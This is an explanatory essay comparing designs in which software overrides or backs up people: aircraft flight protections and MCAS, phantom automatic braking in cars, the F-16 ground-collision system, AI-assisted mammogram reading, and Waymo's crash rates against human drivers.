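Telling pilots when software will intervene doesn't by itself prevent a false intervention. Airbus pilots learn in training that flight computers will lower the nose if the angle of attack gets too high. On October 7, 2008, the computers lowered the nose of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 that was cruising normally at 37,000 feet.

ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators, traces the accident to one of three units that supply air and motion data. The unit started sending brief spikes of wildly wrong data. Two minutes later, the computers pitched the aircraft down for less than two seconds, throwing almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members, and 12 people were seriously hurt.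 A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

The other two units worked properly throughout, so the computers had enough good data to reject the bad values. The computers normally averaged the angle of attack from units 1 and 2. If either differed greatly from the other two units, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This blocked a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. The middle of the three readings would have stayed close to the true angle.

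The ATSB knew of no other case in which this flaw had pitched an aircraft down, in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the related A340s. That rate, about 0.04 events per million hours, was within the limit certification rules allowed for a failure this serious, but Airbus still redesigned the software.

The Qantas crew's knowledge of the protection system probably wasn't the main reason the aircraft survived. The computers' command was very short, and the aircraft lost only 650 feet, with more than 36,000 feet remaining. MCAS acted soon after takeoff, for up to nine seconds at a time, and then acted again. Pilots who know what a system does can diagnose a problem faster, but they still need enough time and a working control to act on the diagnosis.

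### Two sensors or three

Comparing sensors reduces false interventions, but it can make the software miss more real dangers. Suppose each sensor wrongly indicates danger on 1 in 1,000 safe occasions and misses it on 1 in 100 dangerous ones. These rates are invented, and the table assumes the sensors fail independently.

| Software acts when | False interventions per million safe occasions | Misses per million dangerous occasions |
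|---|---|---|
| One sensor indicates danger | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Two sensors both indicate danger | 1 | 19,900 |
| At least two of three indicate danger | 3 | about 300 |

Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates false interventions but almost doubles the misses, because either sensor can prevent the software from acting. This is a good trade for MCAS, because a MAX without it is still flyable and rarely gets near a stall. The choice is harder for automatic emergency braking (AEB), where a miss can mean hitting a pedestrian. Acting when two of three sensors agree produces far fewer false interventions and misses than relying on one sensor, but Qantas 72 shows that the software also has to combine the readings correctly.

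### Phantom braking in Hondas and Teslas

Phantom braking can mean either that AEB wrongly overrides a person who is driving or that cruise control slows the car unnecessarily while the driver acts as its backup. The largest US investigations cover both kinds.

| Vehicles | What braked | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Crashes alleged | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
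| Honda Insight and Passport | AEB | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 | No recall or closing notice |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | AEB | about 3 million | 2,876 | about 1 | 47 | Apparently still pending |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Cruise control, Autopilot or FSD | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 | Closed in June without a recall |

The report rates don't show which cars braked falsely most often. Tesla supplied nearly all the reports about its own cars, and companies may collect complaints differently. News coverage can also prompt owners to complain, and some drivers never report a false stop.

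NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) opened an engineering analysis of the Honda Insight and Passport, a step required before the agency can demand a recall. Honda knew of 412 reports that might be relevant and replied that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limitations. Many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal.

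Drivers and Honda could each be right in different cases. A driver who plans to steer around a turning car may consider the braking false, even though the software responded to a real vehicle as Honda intended. But that difference in judgment can't explain a car that brakes when the road ahead is empty. One owner of a 2021 Accord told NHTSA that the car braked suddenly at the dark shadows under two bridges in their town, and that the car behind had almost hit them (vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026) reproduces the complaint).

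The larger Honda investigation began in February 2022 with 1.7 million vehicles. By April 2024, NHTSA had expanded it to about 3 million and had reports of 93 incidents involving injuries (Sophia and Shah, 2024). Owners also sued, and Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reports that a jury sided with Honda, which said the allegations did not reflect how the system commonly performs. The verdict doesn't decide whether NHTSA will find a safety defect, and CarComplaints lists that investigation as pending.

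In July 2026 Honda offered a software update for 2018–20 Accords and most 2017–19 CR-Vs. Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin for dealers dated July 24, attributed the update to "software programming issues" that could cause unexpected deceleration. A week later Honda replaced the bulletin with a version that dropped this explanation and said the update would "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how strongly the car slows down. The original explanation makes it hard to attribute all the complaints to customers' misunderstanding. The update does not cover the 2020–22 CR-Vs and 2021–22 Accords that NHTSA is investigating.

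The 47 alleged crashes are few compared with the number that AEB probably prevents. Suppose 3 million cars each travel 12,000 miles a year and, without AEB, would hit the vehicle in front at the national rate of about once per 1.4 million miles. They would have about 26,000 such crashes a year, and AEB that halved them would prevent about 13,000. Even if owners had reported only one in every 100 crashes caused by false braking, the true total would be 4,700 over several years. Honda's system may be less effective than average, but it would have to be far worse to do more harm than good. This doesn't excuse leaving the fault in place, since better software could keep most of the benefit and cause fewer false stops.

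Tesla's case concerned cruise control. NHTSA had 354 complaints when it opened the case in February 2022. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes cars that typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is about 3.4 m/s², less than half the deceleration of full emergency braking. NHTSA distinguished this braking from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which sounds a warning when it intervenes.

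Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions. The problem partly coincided with Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

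Drivers worked well as backups against this error because they could feel the braking immediately and correct it with one foot. Noticing that the software has failed to brake is much harder.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from pilots and seems to have avoided most of these problems. It prevents a pilot from flying an undamaged F-16 into the ground. Such crashes often happen because the pilot becomes disoriented or loses consciousness, and they account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

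The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has three main requirements. The most important is to do no harm, meaning that the system must not make a safe situation dangerous. The second is not to interfere with the pilot, and the third is to avoid the ground. The FAA VAIL Project explains that pilots will turn off a system that keeps interfering, so it will save nobody, and that unnecessary pull-ups can distract or disorient them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* gives the same order and describes how the engineers worked out which activations pilots would consider a nuisance.

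Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). The system can wait until the last moment because the aircraft can climb very sharply.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 250 m/s, 30 degrees below the horizon. In a 5 g pull-up, it follows a curve with a radius of roughly 1,600 m and loses about 210 m of height before it levels off. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 125 m. The system could therefore wait until about 335 m above flat ground, plus a safety margin. A conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would normally have pulled up earlier, so waiting this long rarely interferes with intentional low flying. AEB acts late for the same reason.

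The pilot can override Auto GCAS, but it also works when the pilot is unconscious. In 2016 the Air Force released a cockpit video of a student who had passed out in a hard turn. The jet dived while the instructor shouted over the radio, and Auto GCAS pulled it up.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organizations helped develop the system, and nobody can prove that a particular pilot wouldn't have recovered. Still, the evidence is unusually direct, because engineers can check from flight data how close the aircraft came to the ground and whether the pilot was trying to avoid it.

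Carmakers can't simply copy this success, because traffic is much harder to predict than mountains, which don't move and which engineers can map in advance. A false pull-up usually takes the jet into empty sky, but false braking can cause a truck that is following too closely to hit the car from behind.

### Designing an override that can be wrong

MCAS shows why software should have only as much authority as it needs, and why the limit has to cover repeated actions. Each activation could move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees, but there was no limit on the total movement across activations. AEB can't be limited to gentle braking, because that often wouldn't prevent the crash. It is limited in time instead, and releases the brakes once the danger has passed.

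When Boeing expanded MCAS, it needed to recheck its earlier safety assumptions. Relying on a single sensor was much less dangerous when the software could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. Carmakers face a similar problem when they extend AEB to higher speeds, because a false stop that is harmless in a town may cause a serious crash on a highway.

The evidence that telling pilots about such software helps them is mixed. A crew that knew nothing about MCAS landed safely the night before the Lion Air crash, and the Ethiopian crew crashed after Boeing had told their airline about the system. But three flights are too few to show that knowledge doesn't help, and pilots can't practice stopping a system they have never heard of. Disclosure also lets airlines, mechanics and regulators look for faults before an accident.

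A record of each intervention would settle many of the arguments about phantom braking. Investigators could reconstruct what MCAS did because airliners record flight data continuously. US rules don't require a car's crash recorder to save data unless the airbags deploy or the speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Braking at 1 g changes the speed by about 5 km/h in that time, so a false stop without a collision may leave no record for a dealer to check. Carmakers can record more, and a saved camera image would often show whether the system had made a detection error or Honda's customers had misunderstood how it works.

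The hardest choice is how easily a person should be able to override the software. An easy override protects people who are right, but it also lets people who are wrong cancel the help they need. For example, a driver who confuses the pedals in a panic pushes the accelerator to the floor, which cancels emergency braking in many cars.

Suppose AEB activates 1,000 times and half of the stops are false. With an override, drivers cancel 400 of the 500 false stops. If 1 in 100 false stops would cause a crash, the override prevents four crashes. But if drivers also cancel 2% of the 500 necessary stops by mistake, and each of those mistakes leads to a crash, the override causes 10. On these invented figures, drivers would be safer without the override. If 1 in 10 false stops would cause a crash, it would prevent 40 crashes and drivers would be safer with it.

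The right design therefore depends on how dangerous a false intervention is and how often people panic. MCAS needed to be very easy to override because a false activation could kill everyone on board. AEB can reasonably keep braking despite a light press of the accelerator, since most false stops end without a crash. Toyota's Guardian would need a more careful compromise, because if a driver swerved to avoid a child the sensors had missed, the software could steer back.

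Engineers can ease this conflict by choosing an action that people are unlikely to perform by accident, such as pressing a separate switch. That works for a pilot who has several seconds to act, but a driver may have less than one second, and the car may stop or crash before they find the switch.

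## Should AI read mammograms first or second?

Radiologists should probably judge a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, before they see the software's result, but no large trial has compared the two orders directly. AI has improved screening by sorting mammograms before anyone reads them and by checking radiologists' readings afterward. The case for using AI second comes mostly from small experiments, in which radiologists who saw a wrong result before deciding often followed it.

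### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

Most European countries use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms independently. In Germany, if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If they still suspect cancer, they recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy. Most recalls are false alarms. In the German study described below, radiologists recalled about 42 of every 1,000 women, and six turned out to have cancer.

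Missed cancers take longer to come to light. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these cancers grew after the mammogram, while others were visible on it but radiologists missed them. Researchers use interval cancers to estimate sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detects. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists don't recall.

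AI can take several roles in this process, and a program can combine them.

| Role | What the software does | When radiologists see its opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reader | Reads every mammogram separately from the radiologists | In the consensus discussion |
| Safety net | Alerts a radiologist who has marked a highly suspicious mammogram as normal | After judging |
| Triage | Scores each mammogram to determine how many radiologists read it | Often before judging |
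| Marks on the image | Outlines suspicious areas | While judging |
| Sole reader | Clears some mammograms without a radiologist | Never, for those it clears |

AI used as a safety net is a machine-backup design. Showing the AI's marks and labels at the start moves the radiologist toward the supervisor's role, because there is already an answer to check. AI used as an independent reader does the whole job without knowing the radiologist's answer, and the radiologist does the same without knowing the AI's. This arrangement has no equivalent in a car, because a driver and software can't both steer it separately.

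### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The best evidence that AI improves screening comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The other group had standard double reading.

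| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(The detection rates come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.)

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345, in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, according to ONS Voice, an oncology nursing publication.

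The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. The rest may be cancers that the next screening would have found anyway or that would never have caused harm, yet all of them raise sensitivity. However, Gommers and colleagues found the improvement in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to where they started, which are the main concern about overdiagnosis.

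MASAI doesn't isolate the effect of order, because its software also halved the number of readings for most women, directed the second radiologist to the riskiest mammograms, and marked images. Any of these could have affected the result. To test order alone, researchers would have to use the same software and the same number of radiologists per mammogram in both groups, and vary only whether radiologists saw the software's assessment before or after recording their own. MASAI does show that software can assess mammograms before radiologists do without making screening worse, at least when a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

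### PRAIM's safety net

The German PRAIM study tested the screening design closest to automatic emergency braking (AEB). Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used AI software made by Vara, which employs some of the researchers.

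The radiologist read each mammogram without marks from the software. If they called it normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. They could accept or reject the alert.

| Step | Number of women |
|---|---|
| Software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had called it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
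| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Radiologists recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and these diagnoses made up 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist reading the same images could have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

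The same software also labeled 59% of the mammograms in the AI group "normal" before radiologists read them, and the radiologists could see the label in their list of cases. They still sent 8,032 of the women whose mammograms had this label to a consensus conference and found 20 cancers among them. That count excludes any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

The label may have made radiologists less careful, but the data are ambiguous. Among mammograms with the label, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer for the final reading. The difference is based on only 45 cancers and is barely larger than chance would easily produce. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women whose mammograms had the label, at 12 per 1,000 compared with 11, although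 less careful reading would be expected to lower that rate. They read these mammograms in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with neither a label nor an alert, but the labeled ones were probably also easier to read.

After statistical correction, the overall cancer detection rate was 18% higher with AI (interval 6% to 31%), at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7. Radiologists recalled about the same share of women in both groups. But PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it for mammograms labeled "normal" and switched to another program for the rest, which put more of the likely cancers in the control group. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the correction more than doubled the gap. It held up when the researchers tested it in several ways, but the count of alerts and cancers is more reliable because it doesn't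 depend on the correction.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, so finding more of it is only partly a benefit.

### A check after both radiologists have finished

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tried using software as an even later check in Aberdeen. Radiologists and other trained readers completed double reading without seeing the software's results. If they decided not to recall a woman but the software flagged her mammogram, someone looked at it again.

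The software disagreed in 1,345 of 10,889 cases. The extra review led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that routine reading had found. The routine process had already ended for these women, so it is clearer than in PRAIM that the cancers would otherwise have gone undetected in that round.

Finding each cancer took about 122 extra reviews, roughly 11 times as many as in PRAIM. More were needed because two people had already cleared these mammograms, so fewer cancers remained, and because the software flagged a much larger share of women. But 63% of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds, and about 90% took no more than a minute. Often the reviewer only had to check an older mammogram and see that nothing had changed.

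### Replacing one of the two radiologists

ScreenTrustCAD, a study in Stockholm, tested AI as an independent reader. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports that two radiologists and the software read the mammograms of 55,581 women, each without seeing the others' results. If any of the three gave a positive reading, the case went to a consensus discussion, where radiologists could see the software's findings. The researchers could then work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

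| Initial readers | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 |
| AI | 246 | 861 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,716 |

One radiologist plus software found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did, with slightly fewer recalls, probably because people and software make different mistakes. Neither radiologist flagged 19 of the 269 cancers in the table, and the software missed a different 23. Their mistakes overlap more than these counts suggest, because the table leaves out cancers that all three missed.

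The third row is weaker evidence for AI working alone than it seems, because radiologists still decided which of the patients flagged by the AI to recall, and their discussion removed most of the false alarms.

The radiologists also seem to have been too skeptical of the software. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a later analysis of the trial, which found that they recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the software had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Among the recalled women, 22% of those flagged by the software had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. A flag from the software was therefore a third as likely to lead to a recall but about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis (about 10 per 1,000 flags, compared with five). Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two radiologists had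 seen nothing nudged the discussion toward not recalling the woman.

### Wrong advice before the judgment

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The researchers showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

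| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after bad advice. This is strong evidence that advice shown early can mislead experts, but weaker evidence of how many cancers they would miss in practice, because a wrong category doesn't always change whether a woman is recalled. Ten correct suggestions in a row also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and real software would rarely be wrong 30% of the time. All the radiologists saw the advice before judging, so the experiment doesn't show how much better they would have done if they had seen it afterward.

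Software can also mislead readers by leaving a cancer unmarked. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 British screening readers examined 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with real software marking the images. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often. On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, however, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

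AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers concluded vendors should concentrate on reducing misses, because readers may dismiss false marks. That is reasonable, but it comes from a pilot study in which the software missed 35% of the cancers in the test set, far more than it normally would.

How often the software misses a cancer largely determines whether marks help overall. Suppose it misses 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 32 percentage points. Marks then break even if they raise sensitivity for the other 90% by about 4 points, which good software can easily do. If the software misses 35%, the required gain is 17 points. Readers' average performance can therefore improve even as the cancers that the software misses become harder to catch. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists'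 Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas.

### Experiments on who goes first

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned either software or a radiologist to read each case first. The second reader, always a radiologist, could see the first reader's marks and made the final decision. Final accuracy was 80.8% when software read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

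The main reason was that this software raised more false alarms than the radiologists. But when first readings were equally accurate, the second readers were more likely to reach the correct decision if the reading came from software. Telling them whether a person or software had read the case first raised the share of errors they corrected from 14% to 19%.

But the second readers were better at rejecting false alarms than at finding cancers the first reader had missed. Over the whole experiment, they dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms and caught 20 of 52 missed cancers. Drivers who supervise automation likewise have difficulty noticing what it misses. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader, in every case the software, had marked correctly.

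A radiologist made the final decision in both arms, so the experiment compared two kinds of first reader and didn't test software that checks a radiologist afterward. In 2025 Gommers told AuntMinnie, in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that her team was running studies that come closer to testing that. They compare showing AI support as soon as a radiologist opens a case with showing it only on request.

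Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, already advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the software's. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't fully protect trainees. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees rated mammograms and then saw AI results. Some changed their rating because the results showed them something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the software more than themselves.

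Pesapane also recalls computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that American clinics adopted widely. Its makers intended it for a second look after the radiologist's own reading, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. Putting the machine second therefore doesn't guarantee that it will help.

### AI as the only reader

In a Spanish trial, software cleared the mammograms it classed as low risk without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. For comparison, radiologists also double read all 31,301 women's mammograms in the standard way. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% but raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

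The two strategies together found 252 cancers. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy missed 24 of them and standard reading missed 54. The software had classed 11 of the 24 as low risk, so under the AI strategy no radiologist would have seen them. It had passed the other 13 to radiologists, who didn't detect them even with its support.

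PRAIM suggests a similar tradeoff. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labeled "normal". The detection rate would still have been 17% higher than with standard reading, and recalls would have fallen by 15%, but the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the label would have been missed. A program would have to knowingly accept such misses, which it might do if radiologists used the saved time on harder cases.

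### How reading a mammogram differs from driving

Radiologists who check the software's "normal" labels are most like drivers who supervise partial automation, because both get almost no practice at catching the software's errors. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer in about every 7,700 mammograms with that label. PRAIM covered the early period of AI use, and radiologists may check less carefully once they get used to the label, as some of the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have done.

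The biggest difference between driving and reading mammograms is the time available. A driver may have a second or two to react, so automatic emergency braking has to act by itself. A radiologist can take several minutes, so the software only has to flag a possible problem and the radiologist can still make the decision, without the two competing for control.

False alerts also do much less harm in mammography than in driving. PRAIM's software produced about eight alerts per 1,000 mammograms that didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis. A car that braked needlessly on eight of every 1,000 approaches would be undrivable, but a radiologist can look again. In the risk formula, c is close to zero for the alert itself, so engineers can set a much lower threshold than they could for AEB and catch more cancers. For the women, c isn't quite zero, because 337 of them were recalled after a radiologist accepted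 an alert and turned out not to have cancer.

Radiologists get slower feedback than drivers. A driver usually finds out immediately that the car failed to brake, while a missed cancer may not be found for a year or more, possibly at another hospital. This makes it hard for radiologists to learn from experience how far to trust the software, or to notice that they have started to trust it too much.

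Saving labor also matters more in screening than in driving. Drivers aren't usually paid, so AEB can be worthwhile without saving labor. Many screening programs are short of radiologists, and software that only backs them up does little to relieve the shortage because they still read every mammogram. Triage and sole reading save far more time, so hospitals have a strong reason to let the software go first, even if radiologists judge better when it goes second.

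## Should the human still drive once the machine drives better?

The evidence favors letting the machine drive on the city streets where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operates. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers do there, and no backup software on sale prevents nearly as large a share of a driver's crashes. Nobody has published data good enough to support the same conclusion for other roads or other companies' software, so a person backed up by software is still the safer choice in those cases.

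### How often Waymo's cars crash

In July 2026 IIHS reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The study covered four cities from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and only miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. At the human rate, it would have had about 200.

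In Waymo's own published comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had 58. The two analyses agree less closely on individual cities.

| City | All police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 (IIHS) | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
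|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | Not included | 87% fewer |

The Austin result in the IIHS study means little because it rests on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so a single crash more or less changes the percentage greatly.

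The smaller gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may account for it. The comparison method could also contribute. IIHS used average crash rates for whole urban areas, while Waymo adjusts its crash rates for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. If those are the busiest streets, the IIHS method understates Waymo's advantage.

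The IIHS researchers also had to decide which crashes to count. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full study, reduced 1,692 reports from all driverless companies to 736 separate crashes on public roads. For each crash, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, and answered yes or maybe for 22%. Those judgments are subjective, but the researchers would have had to count three times as many of Waymo's crashes to eliminate the gap.

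Waymo uses a different correction in its own figures. It assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Neither analysis covers freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Even 271 million miles is too few to measure deaths separately, since human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Other driverless companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS wants NHTSA to make them disclose the mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

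### Comparing Waymo with a driver who has AEB

The 49% reduction for automatic emergency braking (AEB) isn't comparable to Waymo's 68% reduction, which covers crashes of every kind. The AEB figure covers only crashes into the vehicle in front, and amounts to a reduction of about 4% in all the crashes a car is in.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, which is the closest match to the AEB figure. If AEB works as well on city streets as elsewhere, a driver who has it would hit the vehicle in front more than five times as often as a Waymo car. The true ratio is probably higher, because some of the human drivers in the comparison had AEB.

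Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, which is some evidence that they don't brake unpredictably. Being hit from behind is still their most common kind of injury crash, or close to it. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear crashes, whichever vehicle was in front, make up about half of its cars' injury crashes. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers.

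### The crossover point

The risk formula for a primary and a backup gives the condition under which a person should keep driving. A driverless car with no backup crashes whenever its software makes a dangerous error, which happens with probability p_m. A driver with a machine backup is safer only if

p_h·q_m + (1 − p_h)·f·c < p_m

Here p_h is the driver's error rate and q_m is the share of those errors that the backup misses. The last term on the left is the harm from false interventions. If that harm is negligible, the condition becomes q_m < p_m/p_h. When software errs a third as often as a person, the backup has to catch more than two-thirds of the person's errors.

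Crash rates are only a rough proxy for error rates, because other road users cause some crashes. The table shows how good a backup would have to be to match Waymo. The last column is for a backup whose false interventions cause one crash for every 20 that an unaided driver would have.

| Kind of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers | Share the backup must prevent | Share if it also causes some crashes |
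|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (IIHS) | 68% fewer | More than 68% | More than 73% |
| With an injury (IIHS) | 81% fewer | More than 81% | More than 86% |
| With a serious injury or death (Waymo) | 95% fewer | More than 95% | Practically all |

No backup on sale comes close to preventing 68% of all crashes. But these figures are for an average driver, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. For someone who crashes half as often as average, the backup would have to prevent only 36% of police-reportable crashes. The crossover therefore comes later for careful drivers, although most of them would still need a better backup than they can buy.

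In theory, a much better backup is possible. Suppose a driver makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million occasions and driverless software makes 320. If the same software monitored the driver, and missed the driver's errors only as often as it makes its own, fewer than one error per million occasions would go uncorrected, compared with 320 if the software drove alone.

This is the attraction of Toyota's Guardian, but the calculation assumes that software can prevent a crash as easily when it backs up a driver as when it drives. A driverless car can slow down early whenever it is unsure, but a backup system has to wait to avoid intervening unnecessarily, and some crashes become unavoidable while it waits. Nobody yet knows how much of a driver's risk software can remove without in effect taking over the driving.

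### When a person has the final say over better software

Experiments on other tasks suggest that if software drives better than people, letting a person overrule it would often make the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations.

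People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which was better:

- When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).
- When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment, while people who are worse at it overrule the software in the wrong cases.

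The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because when researchers measure two scores with some error and pick the higher one, that score is partly luck. But this bias is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.46 and −0.54.

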